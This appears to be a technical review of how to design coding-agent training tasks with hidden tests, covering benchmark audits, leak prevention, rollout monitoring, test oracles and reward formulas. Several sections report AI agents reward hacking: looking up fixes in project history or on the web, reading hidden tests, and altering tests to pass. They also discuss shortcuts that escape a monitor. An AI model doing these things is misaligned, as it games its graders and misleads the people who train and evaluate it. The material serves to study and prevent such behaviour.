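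Many pipelines check only whether the issue text is clear. Badertdinov and colleagues keep a task if three language models all rate its issue text as adequate for implementation, but this doesn't check whether the tests require something the text omits. Dobrovolskii and colleagues later had a model judge 364 tasks that they had built with the same pipeline. It found that the hidden tests required undocumented interfaces or exact outputs in 82% of the tasks and had insufficient coverage in 89%. Those rates may be too high, because in a separate trial on 65 tasks, a stricter procedure with three judges caught 49 of the 51 defective tasks but also rejected 7 of the 14 acceptable ones.

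Human reviewers can be unreliable too. Two engineers separately reviewed the same 65 tasks and marked 44 and 41 as defective, but they agreed on only 40 tasks. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.15. After discussion, they classed 21 of the 25 disputed tasks as defective, usually because one had noticed a fault the other had missed. A single reviewer would evidently let many unfair tests through.

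### Whether filtering improves training

The Qwen Team trained an internal model by reinforcement learning with and without its quality filter. The training curves show that the model trained with the filter scored higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that bad tasks were much more common among those a model never solved than among those it solved often. A designer who selects the hardest tasks for training is therefore likely to include broken ones, which also waste computing time.

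Ye and colleagues measured a larger effect. They trained the same model separately on their 5,545 filtered tasks and on about 8,000 tasks from before the filtering. On DeepSWE, an outside benchmark of long programming tasks, the model scored 10.0% before training, about 17.1% after training on the larger set and 21.7% after training on the filtered one. Even training on a random 3,000 of the filtered tasks gave better results than training on the unfiltered 8,000. On SWE-Bench Pro, the model scored only 0.6 points higher with the full filtered set than with the unfiltered one.

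The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fairness, because the filtered tasks had also been stripped of leaked solutions, run repeatedly and selected for mixed outcomes, which favours tasks of a suitable difficulty. Any of these steps could account for part of the gain. Still, the two studies agree, and an agent would probably learn less well from rewards that often contradicted its instructions.

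### Audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because many tests still rejected correct work even though three experts had screened each task. OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found 59.4% of the audited tasks faulty. Tests enforced particular implementation details in 35.5% of the audited tasks and checked functions that the description did not mention in 18.8%. The remaining faulty tasks had other problems.

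The other reason was contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions were in the models' training data. The two problems reinforce each other. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task statement does not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of Django had introduced a parameter of that name. An unfair test can therefore favour a model that remembers the original fix over one that reasons well from the statement, and using the test in training would reward remembering the fix.

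OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its 731 public tasks come with requirements and interface descriptions written by people, which ought to have prevented many of these faults. Five months later, OpenAI audited it. An automated filter examined the task statements, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then studied these in detail, with a researcher making the final decision, and classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they classed 249 as broken (34.1%). The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both totals leave out any broken tasks it missed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

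Dan and colleagues, from the companies Scale AI and Reflection AI, went through all 731 tasks to repair the benchmark. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged ones. The final count was:

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the statement omits | 119 | 22 | Correct work fails |
| Statement and tests contradict each other | 10 | 5 | Correct work fails |
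| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Incomplete work passes |
| Statement gives away the tests or the solution | 18 | 4 | Task becomes too easy |
| Faulty grader or environment | 228 | 19 | Correct work fails |
| Other | 15 | 6 | None established |

Of the 480 tasks (66%), 223 had task-specific changes only to their grading files, for example to stop the grader from running a whole project's tests when it needed those of one package, so the 66% is not a rate of unfair tests. Omissions and contradictions affected 156 tasks (21%). Many of the repairs to these tasks added a short detail during a final pass over the whole set, and some agents may have guessed that detail correctly before it was added.

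In one task, a security scanner had to list installed applications. When the scanner could not read an application's name, the hidden test required `Sample`, but agents reported `Sample.app`, the name of the folder. The reference solution removed the `.app` ending, but the task statement didn't include this rule. No agent passed until the engineers added it to the statement, after which all five systems in the comparison passed.

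The best system now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so nearly all of them can be passed. This is weaker evidence that the task statements give enough information to pass the tests, because the models may have memorized some of the public fixes.

Dobrovolskii and colleagues measured how much the tests alone can distort a score. They took 63 *Longtail-SWE* tasks whose statements had not changed during repair, and graded the same Claude Opus 5.5 patches with the old tests and the new ones. The pass rate rose from 29.1% with the old tests to 67.2% with the new ones. Opus 5.5 was one of several models that helped refine the new tests, which may have biased them towards its own patches. But the pass rate of a weaker model, Qwen 3.8 27B, also roughly doubled, from 15.2% to 31.0%.

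### Statements that give too much away

An author can make almost any test fair by copying its requirements into the statement, but the agent then has less to work out. One *Longtail-SWE* task asks for a way to merge two statistical summaries. Its statement grew from 68 words to 401 when it was repaired, while the tests stayed the same. The new text covers which value to keep when both summaries contain one, what to return for a missing combination, the phrase a warning must include, and how to merge three or more summaries. An agent can turn each of these requirements into a check, so it still practises writing and running tests but has much less to decide about what to test.

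Dan and colleagues require a task statement to describe any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but to leave out how the reference solution implements it. One statement, for an email program, originally specified which block of code to edit inside the decryption function. The repaired version describes the error the program must report when decryption fails, and the agent has to work out where to make the change.

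Such leaks are common in real bug reports because users and developers often suggest a fix. Dobrovolskii and colleagues removed these hints from 56 of their 202 tasks. A language model may also leak the solution if it sees it before writing the task statement, so Badertdinov and colleagues, who generate statements from pull requests and their code changes, filter out suspected leaks.

They also attach to each task an automatically generated list of the functions and classes the tests use, with their signatures (the inputs each one takes). This is an easy fix for tests like the one that imports `get_annotation`, but it would also reveal to the agent that the original programmer had put the type hints in a separate helper function. Ye and colleagues' rule against private names avoids that hint but loses some tasks.

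It is hard to tell when a task statement gives away the solution, because a precise description of the required behaviour can look much like a description of the code. When Dan and colleagues' engineers examined the flagged tasks, they rejected the flags on 45 of them, and 26 of those rejected flags were for a leaked solution.

Benchmark maintainers have a reason to lengthen task statements instead of loosening tests, because Dan and colleagues argue that weakening a test to fit its instruction changes what the benchmark measures. Someone building tasks for training has no earlier scores to keep comparable and can loosen the test, as in the repair of the error message. This keeps the statement short and closer to what a user would write.

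This doesn't work when several behaviours are reasonable but the test accepts only one, as with ranges that only touch. The calendar task could keep requirement 3, or drop it and leave touching ranges out of the hidden tests. Adding a sentence about short meetings inside long ones would be a mistake, because requirement 2 already settles that case and the task is meant to test whether the agent finds it.

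The existing code can also supply details that the task statement omits. OpenAI gave its investigator agents the whole repository so that they could distinguish real gaps from ambiguities that nearby code resolves. If the calendar library already had a function that joined touching appointments, the task author could remove requirement 3 and let the agent find that convention in the code.

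## Keeping the grading tests out of the agent's reach

An agent may still be able to find a test after its file is deleted from the working folder. Coding agents usually have a command line, often with administrator rights, so they can read almost anything on the machine and, unless blocked, much of the internet. In the calendar task, copies of the 12 hidden tests could remain in a folder that the grader uses, in the project's saved history, or on the website where the library's developers publish their code. The reference solution needs the same protection, because an agent that copies it will pass every hidden test without seeing any of them. Test results can leak too. During the training of *FrogNano*, the agent saw neither the fail-to-pass tests nor their outcomes.

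Leaks are common. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model in 147 environments for coding and other work, 60 of which gave the agent some of the reference material. Most of these leaks came through the environment's messages, such as feedback on a failed submission. The SWE-rebench V2 environment, for instance, returned the name and result of every hidden test after each failure. The team cut such messages down to a verdict, a score and counts.

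### Grading in a clean copy

The designer should keep the tests and the reference solution outside the agent's container, and bring the tests in only after the agent submits. Grading can then go as follows:

1. The environment ends the agent's turn and stops any programs the agent left running, which could otherwise interfere with the tests.
2. It collects the agent's changes and applies them to a fresh copy of the starting project in a new container.
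3. It restores every visible test file that the agent changed, then adds the hidden tests.
4. It runs the tests and takes the result directly from the grader.
5. It sends the reward to the training system and deletes the container.

The training method in *One to More, More to One* (2026) uses a fresh copy so that nothing else the agent altered, such as an installed package, can affect the grade. *sudo L7* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can work like senior engineers, never takes the grade from a file the agent could have modified. This precaution is reasonable because Zarov and colleagues found a test runner that read its result from such a file.

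Grading in the agent's own container is harder to secure. The agents in *Avalon-M1* could rewrite almost any file there, including the compiler and the tools that a checking program would rely on, so a check run inside the container proves little. Instead, a server outside the container compares the tools and the graded inputs with a record made before the agent started. Zarov and colleagues also considered building and grading the agent's work on that server, but decided against it because the agent's code would run next to the reference answers.

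The harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, can also leak tests. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to rewrite the harness during training to make the agent more successful. The starting harness blocked access to the hidden tests, and an automated gate checked each rewrite for attempts to restore it. In a separate search with a fixed agent, the gate rejected all six proposed rewrites for such attempts. Chen and colleagues found no such access in the five new harnesses added to the main run, though they note that reading the code cannot rule out other ways the tests could leak.

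### Removing later history

Software projects keep a history of every change. When a task is based on a past fix, the downloaded project often includes changes made after the task's starting point, including the fix and its tests. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this leak, because the history is already on the agent's disk. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) distinguishes this leak from contaminated training data, because the agent can find the solution in its environment during the attempt even if the model never memorised it.

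*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when such a leak stays open during reinforcement learning. In one run, a 9-billion-parameter model looked into the later history in about 5% of rollouts at training step 10 and in 99% by step 200. Looking raised mean reward by 0.30, where a correct solution earns 1. An evaluator can correct an inflated score by closing the leak and rerunning the test, but Liu and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to look up answers has to be retrained.

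Clean-up can fail without anyone noticing. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that its setup code had removed later history only from Python projects. For other languages, the code had cut the link to the online copy but left the local history in place. The benchmark's builders then removed that history and reran eight models on 300 tasks. No model's score rose, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell by 8.0 percentage points. Liu and colleagues had designed their clean-up so that an error would not stop a rollout, and one run went 240 steps before they discovered that the clean-up was missing. They now inspect the cleaned project for links to other versions instead of trusting that the commands ran.

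Replacing the whole history with a single snapshot of the starting code is simpler. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) recommends this partly because earlier history can also reveal a solution. If an old bug has come back, its first fix may show how to repair it again. But an engineer would be right to consult that fix, so deleting the whole history also removes legitimate evidence. For most training tasks, keeping the history up to the starting point seems better, provided someone checks that nothing later remains.

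### CodeMidas's clean-up and leak search

The CodeMidas tasks are especially prone to leaks because the agent must rebuild a feature that the project already had. Suppose the task's author deleted `merge_ranges` from the calendar library's source code. The function might still exist in a compiled version from an earlier build, a cached copy, or a release of the library installed elsewhere on the machine.

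Ye and colleagues therefore remove compiled outputs, cached copies and any files left behind by the AI agents that built the task. They also remove the project's original tests of the deleted feature, which would show the solver what to build. They keep the packages, sample data and build scripts that a finished solution needs to run. The new grading tests stay outside the environment until grading.

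They then ask an agent to recover a solution without doing the programming. The agent searches everything the solver could see, including installed copies of the project, and records the commands and outputs behind each suspected leak. A separate review compares this evidence with the reference solution and the tests. If the review confirms that the leaked material would let an agent skip the work, the pipeline rejects the task. The review is needed because a suspicious file may be useless, for instance if it holds only code the solver already has.

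Leftover software can also give the agent a clue, even if it contains no readable solution. In a benchmark task about a bug in jq, a data-processing tool, the environment included a newer copy of jq without the bug. When the agent could not reproduce the bug, it inferred that someone had already fixed it and started searching for the fix.

One search before training will not find every leak. Zarov and colleagues first found many kinds of leak in the rollouts, which they audited every one to three days. Each audit included a check of the three highest-scoring attempts in each environment to see how the agent had earned its reward. By the end of training, they had made 305 fixes of various kinds.

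### Restricting the network

Most of these tasks come from public projects, so the fix, and often the tests, remain on the internet even after the container is cleaned. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit at Cursor, a coding-tools company, of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. An AI auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known fix, instead of working it out, in 63% of its successful attempts. The model found the fix on the web in 57% of all attempts and in the project's history in 9%. In other cases, one agent came across a web page showing a benchmark's hidden tests and reference solutions, and another obtained hidden test files and copied the expected error text into its code.

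Closing only one of these routes tends to send agents to the other. After Zarov and colleagues removed the later history from one environment, 24 of 66 attempts fetched the project or the fix from the internet. Those attempts earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. When Jain closed both routes, Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Some of the larger drops may come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, but the audit suggests that most of Opus 4.8's loss came from losing access to the answers.

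The restrictions must operate outside the container, because the agent can change settings inside it. If a task needs no internet access, the designer can block it completely. Otherwise, a filter can allow only the necessary sites. Package registries, from which programs download the libraries they use, need particular care because they may offer a later release of the project the agent is meant to fix. The filter in *Avalon-M1* can block individual addresses on a permitted site. It also allows wider access during setup and tightens the rules before the agent's first command.

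Blocking the network can make grading fail. Liu and colleagues excluded nine SWE-bench Verified tasks because their tests contact live websites, so even the reference solution fails offline. In training, such a task would give every rollout a reward of 0. An alternative to blocking the network is to use tasks with no published answer. The *FrogNano* tasks, for example, start from real projects, but a model generates the request, the solution and the tests.

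### Agents that still look up the answer

Hidden tests examine only the finished code, so a copied fix earns the same reward as one the agent worked out. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team measured how often this and related behaviour occurred after it had removed later history and disabled the network for tasks that did not need it. An automated review classified the training rollouts of a Qwen-Turbo model, which passed the tests in 59.99% of cases overall:

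| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate in those rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history for a fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Choosing changes by reasoning about the grader | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Altering test settings or the test environment | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving an actual solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
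| Altering tests or their expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |

Only rollouts with one of the two kinds of look-up passed more often than average. Agents still searched the project's history in a fifth of rollouts, but those rollouts passed slightly less often than average, which suggests that the clean-up had removed most of the benefit. Retrieving a solution was rare. It happened in 4.32% of rollouts, and 72.34% of those passed, so about 3% of all rollouts both retrieved a solution and passed. But in the *Arctic-SWE* run, a habit that was about as rare at first became almost universal.

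These associations are all weak and may not be causal. For example, agents may alter tests more often when a task is already going badly, which would lower the pass rate for that behaviour whether or not the alteration helped. The categories are also broad. One case counted as altering tests involved an agent that added a new file to Django's test folder to reproduce a bug, although its instructions said not to change the tests. Penalising every such case would discourage agents from writing their own checks, which hidden tests are supposed to encourage.

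### Monitoring the rollouts

Since the remaining shortcuts depend on what the agent chooses to do, the Qwen Team added a monitor to the training. It checks each rollout's commands, network access, opened and edited files, and final changes for known signs that the agent looked up the answer, such as opening the original fix online. If it finds one, it lowers the reward. At regular intervals, an AI reviewer reads a sample of recent rollouts, mainly those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the team adds any recurring new shortcut to the monitor's list.

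The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro. The averages were:

| Measure | What it counts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack rate | Rollouts that trigger the monitor, whether or not they pass | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Hacked resolved rate | Rollouts that pass the tests and trigger the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
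| Clean resolved rate | Rollouts that pass the tests without triggering the monitor | 40.22% | 60.53% |

The ordinary pass rate, which is the sum of the last two rows, was about 68.8% for the model trained without the monitor and 61.1% for the model trained with it, so a team that looked only at test results would have preferred the first model. Near the end of that model's training, its clean resolved rate dropped sharply while its pass rate stayed high.

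The 20-point rise in the clean rate probably overstates how much better the monitored model became at programming. The clean rate counts every task where the unmonitored model looked up the answer as a failure, though the model might have solved some of them unaided. The same monitor also penalizes the model during training and checks it afterwards, so a model that learned a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would appear clean. Rerunning both models with the history removed and the network blocked, as Jain did with other models, would show more directly what each can do alone. Even then, either model could reproduce a fix it remembers from its training data.

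## Giving the agent something to check its work against

Without access to the grading tests or the published fix, the agent has to find its own evidence that its code is right. It can easily run the code, but knowing what the code should output is harder. Software testers call this the test-oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. If the agent derives the expected outputs from the same reasoning it used to write the code, its checks will tend to agree with the code even when the code is wrong.

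*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, illustrates the problem with a function that identifies leap years. Suppose it returns "false" for 1900. To judge that answer, a tester needs a source for the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Two tests of this function can have identical code even if one relies on a written rule and the other on a model's guess. The review therefore classifies oracles by what a tester would cite to defend the verdict.

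Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. An unsound oracle misses errors, and an incomplete one raises false alarms that can lead an agent to try to fix code that already works.

Language models choose test inputs much better than they predict the right outputs. *Nexus* (2025) examined the incorrect tests that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, wrote for seven benchmarks, and traced about 80% or more of the errors on each benchmark to the expected output. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o for ten tests per problem on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. About 90% of the expected outputs were right, but they were all right for only 59% of the problems. Newer models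 probably do better, but one wrong expected output will still make a correct program fail.

### What the statement and the project supply

An example in the task statement is strong evidence because the task's author supplied its expected output. Requirement 3 of the calendar task gives the example of 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00, which must become one range. If the function keeps them apart, the code is almost certainly wrong. If it joins them, that still doesn't show whether it handles a short meeting inside a long one. The agent can write new cases from the requirements to test this. Under requirement 2, for example, 9:00–17:00 and 10:00–11:00 must become 9:00–17:00. But the agent has to work out the expected output from its own reading of the text, so a misreading produces a wrong test.

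The project's existing tests check old behaviour and don't cover `merge_ranges`. Even for old behaviour, they won't catch a fault that predates them if their expected outputs reflect it.

An agent's own tests can have the same problem. If it runs the faulty `merge_ranges` on the nested ranges and copies the output, 9:00–11:00, into a test as the expected answer, the test will pass. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites evidence that model-written tests tend to capture the code's actual behaviour in this way. Such a test can catch a later edit that changes the behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the behaviour was right.

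When the task is to fix a bug, the agent can reproduce the reported fault before it changes anything. This gives it a check that has failed at least once, whereas a test that has never failed may not exercise the relevant code at all. The agent hardly needs a specification to recognize a crash as a fault, but it can recognize a wrong value only if the bug report states or implies the right one. The reproduction covers only the reported case, so a fix can handle that case and leave the cause in place. The environment must also contain the fault. In the jq task, the agent had a newer copy without the bug, so it went looking for the published fix.

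Agents often write no oracle. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) studied runs on SWE-bench Verified by models from late 2025. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files, they contained an average of about 20 statements that printed a value and only five assertions per task. Printing helps an agent understand unfamiliar code, but the agent must then judge for itself whether the value is correct, and a wrong time range such as 9:00–11:00 can look reasonable.

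### A second implementation

An agent can also write a simpler program that does the same job and compare the two programs' outputs on many inputs, which is called differential testing. For the calendar task, the simpler program could mark every minute that any range covers and then list the unbroken stretches. It would be slow, but it never has to update the end of a range, so it can't repeat the original mistake. On the nested ranges it returns 9:00–17:00, which differs from the original program's output and so reveals the bug. The agent doesn't have to work out expected outputs, so it can try thousands of random inputs.

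When the two programs disagree, either one could be wrong. For example, if the list contains an empty range, from 9:00 to 9:00, the minute-marking program drops it because it covers no minutes, while the main function keeps it. The problem statement doesn't require removing empty ranges, so an agent that changed the main function to match the simpler program would break correct code.

Mehta and colleagues describe a more ambitious comparison by the model they had trained with hidden tests. The model had to implement a console in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. It wrote an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, in Python and compared the circuit with the emulator instruction by instruction. This is much more informative than comparing only the final results because it can identify the first instruction where the two differ.

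A Python program and a circuit description differ enough that a wiring mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the other. But a misunderstanding of the specification could easily recur, since the same model wrote both. Mughal and Bilal similarly rank a separately developed reference implementation as the most independent kind of check, and agreement among several programs by the same model as the least independent. They base this ranking on a conceptual argument, not on measured error rates.

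### Starting from a known answer

Sometimes an agent cannot calculate the right output for a given input, but it can choose an output and work back to an input that should produce it. Mehta and colleagues give two examples.

The first task required a two-dimensional spectral solver, a program that approximates the solution of a differential equation by adding up smooth functions such as waves. The container did not include the reference functions. Before training, the model decided the problem was effectively one-dimensional and built a one-dimensional solver. It validated the solver against reference data it had constructed under the same assumption, so the test could not expose the mistake.

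After training, the model used the method of manufactured solutions. It chose a formula for a two-dimensional solution, derived the input that makes the formula an exact solution, and checked whether its solver recovered the formula from that input. The comparison exposed an instability in the solver before the model submitted its work.

A simpler equation than the one in the task shows how this works:

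−(∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²) = g

The solver receives g and must find u. The agent chooses u = sin(x) sin(2y) and differentiates it to get g = 5 sin(x) sin(2y). Given this g and matching boundary values, a correct solver returns the chosen u, apart from small numerical errors. A solver that ignored the y direction would return a result five times too large, but it would have passed if the agent had chosen u = sin(x), which does not vary with y. The method also cannot reveal that the agent is solving the wrong equation, because the agent would derive g from that equation too.

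The second task, from SWE-Marathon, is to write a program that decompresses Zstandard files. The environment had no Zstandard program to compare with and no test inputs. The trained model first wrote a compressor. It could then compress its own data, run the decompressor on the result and check that the output matched the original. This round-trip test works for any pair of operations that undo each other, such as saving and loading a file.

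A round trip can miss many errors, though. If the agent misunderstands the format in the same way in both programs, they will work together but fail on files made by other compressors. A compressor can also use only some of the format's features, while a decompressor has to handle all of them, so a simple compressor leaves much of the decompressor untested. Giving the agent one real compressed file with its original contents would help reveal a shared misunderstanding.

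Mehta and colleagues took all three cases from tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards. The cases show what evidence an agent can build for itself, but little about how often it does so.

### Properties that any correct output must satisfy

An agent can check an output without knowing the exact answer. The list that `merge_ranges` returns must be in order, no two of its ranges may overlap or touch, and merging it again must not change it. The faulty function still passes all three checks on the nested ranges, because it returns a single range, 9:00–11:00, which is in order, overlaps nothing and stays the same when merged again.

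The agent can catch this fault by checking another property, that each original range lies inside one of the returned ranges, because 9:00–17:00 does not lie inside 9:00–11:00. But a function that always returned one range, from the earliest start to the latest end, would satisfy every property so far. To catch that, the agent can check that the result never covers more time than the sum of the original ranges' lengths.

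The agent can also compare two runs of the same program. Adding a meeting that lies inside an existing range should leave the result unchanged. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. The faulty function breaks this one because it returns 9:00–17:00 for the long meeting alone and 9:00–11:00 once the short one is added.

Properties suit random testing, and those that follow directly from the problem statement rarely raise false alarms. But it is hard to find a set of properties that excludes wrong answers. Agents seem to use few checks of this kind. In the test files that Chen, Peng and colleagues examined, 52% to 60% of each model's assertions required an exact value. Only 4% to 9% accepted a range or an approximate value, or expected a particular error.

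### When a check pays

A check helps when it leads the agent to repair wrong code and hurts when it leads the agent to break correct code. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let

- c be the chance that the first solution is right,
- d the chance that the check detects an error in a wrong solution,
- r the chance that the agent then repairs the error,
- f the chance that the check raises a false alarm on a correct solution, and
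- b the chance that the false alarm leads the agent to break the code.

Without a check, the agent succeeds with probability c. With a check, a wrong solution becomes right with probability dr, and a right solution becomes wrong with probability fb. The chance of success is then c(1 − fb) + (1 − c)dr, and subtracting c gives the gain:

gain = (1 − c)dr − cfb

With d = 0.4, r = 0.6, f = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the gain is 0.5 × 0.24 − 0.5 × 0.03 = +0.105 if the first solution is right half the time. If it is right 90% of the time, the gain is 0.1 × 0.24 − 0.9 × 0.03 = −0.003. The check is then slightly harmful, because few errors are left to find and many correct solutions can be spoiled. The gain is zero when the probability that the first solution is right is c = dr/(dr + fb), or about 0.89.

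*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) splits a model's accuracy after self-correction in the same way, into the chance that a right answer stays right and the chance that a wrong one becomes right. Chen, Tao and colleagues came close to measuring this accuracy for code. Four models from 2024 each wrote a program and a set of tests, ran the program on the tests, and revised it if any failed. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after two rounds in which the model saw the details of each failure. The last three columns cover contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

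| Model | HumanEval | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1 → 91.5 | 89.3 → 87.4 | 33.1 → 38.3 | 6.0 → 8.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 → 87.2 | 93.1 → 85.5 | 48.0 → 43.3 | 16.4 → 8.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 73.8 | 72.3 → 63.5 | 10.3 → 12.0 | 2.6 → 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 86.0 → 83.5 | 74.8 → 66.7 | 23.4 → 21.1 | 8.6 → 8.6 |

Every model got worse on HumanEval and on the easy contest problems. Results on the harder problems were mixed, so a low c is evidently not enough for checking to help. When the researchers used HumanEval's own tests in the same procedure, all four models improved, which suggests that the faulty expected outputs were the main cause of the damage. The models also did better when they used no expected outputs and instead examined the intermediate values of the running program, which raised their overall LiveCodeBench scores by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

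Training can change these probabilities. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to alternate between writing code and testing it. On LiveCodeBench, the model corrected 10.56% of its initially wrong solutions and broke only 0.18% of the right ones. If those rates held at every level of difficulty, checking would raise accuracy until about 98% of first solutions were right. But the training also rewarded the model directly for writing correct tests, so the result does not show that hidden tests alone would have the same effect.

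### Why visible tests and easy tasks teach little checking

In training, a solution counts as right if it passes the grading tests. An agent that can run those tests will usually have fixed every failure before it considers writing its own check, so c is close to 1 and the first term of the formula is nearly zero. The second term shrinks too, because an agent that breaks its code after a false alarm can rerun the grading tests and undo the damage. The gain from a self-written check is therefore close to zero. The check might still find a real fault that the grading tests miss, but fixing it doesn't increase the agent's reward.

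Hiding the tests restores the gain only if the agent often gets the task wrong at first. Suppose four of eight rollouts include a check. With c = 0.5 and the other numbers as before, those four produce 2.42 successes on average and the other four produce 2. The difference is small within one group, but training over thousands of tasks could reinforce checking. With c = 0.9, the averages are 3.59 and 3.6, so training would not favour checking. If longer rollouts carry any penalty, it would favour skipping the check.

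An experiment by Chen, Peng and colleagues is consistent with this, though it involved no training. GPT-5.2 normally wrote test files for only 2.4% of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and it solved 359. When prompted to write at least one test file, it used 20% more output tokens and again solved 359, gaining 27 tasks and losing 27 others. The agent attempted each task only once per prompt, so chance could account for many of those changes. It could run existing tests and short commands under both prompts, so the experiment measured the value of extra test files, not of checking in general.

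### Choosing tasks and setting turn limits

The formula suggests choosing tasks that the agent often gets wrong at first but can repair once it sees the error. The agent may learn as little about checking from very hard tasks as from easy ones, because r is close to zero when it can't fix the errors it finds. The final pass rate doesn't distinguish these cases well. A designer could save a copy of the code just before the agent's first check, grade it after the rollout ends, and compare the result with the final grade. Over many rollouts, this gives estimates of c, dr and fb for each kind of task, as long as the agent never sees the extra grade.

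The task must also allow d to be well above zero, which an unfair hidden test prevents. The agent needs a way to run the program. It often also needs a numerical library, sample data or a second programming language to build a comparison. These may be missing if a designer has stripped down the environment to prevent leaks.

Removing a leak can also remove the agent's best way to check its work. The agent could have used a working Zstandard program as an independent reference, but it could also have had its own program call the existing one. Desai and colleagues count handing the work to a forbidden reference implementation as a shortcut. A designer could instead supply a few compressed files with their original contents as public samples, and keep other files for grading.

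Limits on the length of a rollout affect checking more than most other work, because agents do much of their checking late. In the runs that Chen, Peng and colleagues studied, the last step in which an agent wrote a test file came, on average, between 67% and 86% of the way through, depending on the model and whether it solved the task. If an unfinished rollout earns 0, a tight limit penalises agents that check. In the illustration with c = 0.5, a 10% chance that the check makes the rollout run out of turns would cut the gain from 0.105 to about 0.04. Mehta and colleagues left rollouts that hit a length limit out of the training update. This avoids penalising long checks, but the agent learns nothing from those rollouts.

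Each extra round of checking adds less than the one before. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that the chances of keeping a right answer and correcting a wrong one stay the same in every round, and derives an upper limit on accuracy. With the invented numbers above, success rises from 50% to 60.5% after one round, 68% after two and 74% after three, and cannot exceed 89%. In practice, an agent learns nothing new by repeating the same check, so later rounds help only if they provide different evidence.

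The turn limit can be lower in training than in use. Jin and colleagues trained their model with at most three turns, but its score kept rising when they allowed more, from 36.9% on the first turn to 42.4% on the nineteenth. Their tasks were self-contained contest problems, where a single turn could hold a whole program or a set of tests. An agent in a large repository may need dozens of steps to set up one useful check, so its limit should leave enough room to build a check, run it and fix the errors it reveals at least once.

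## Turning hidden test results into a reward

When the agent submits, the grader produces a list of passes and failures, but training requires a single number. The formula that converts the list determines whether a rollout in which the agent tried a nested range earns a higher reward than one in which it didn't, and by how much.

### Comparing rollouts of the same task

Mehta and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both used group-relative training, which reinforces the rollouts that beat the average for their task. A rollout's advantage, A, measures how far it is above or below that average:

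A = (R − m) / s

Here R is the rollout's reward, m is the group's average reward, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. If two of the eight calendar rollouts succeed under an all-or-nothing reward, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58.

Comparing rollouts within one task accounts for the task's difficulty. A reward of 0.5 is good if most attempts score 0.2 and poor if most score 0.9. Some versions compare each rollout with the average of the others and don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by it enlarges small differences when the rewards are close together, which matters once a designer gives partial credit.

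### Three reward formulas

Suppose the finished code passes f of a task's N fail-to-pass tests and g of its M pass-to-pass tests. Three common rewards are:

- All-or-nothing: R = 1 if f = N and g = M, and otherwise R = 0.
- Fraction of tests passed: R = (f + g) / (N + M).
- Gated fraction: R = f / N if g = M, and otherwise R = 0.

Mehta and colleagues used the gated fraction, which gives partial credit for new behaviour but reduces the reward to zero if any pass-to-pass test fails.

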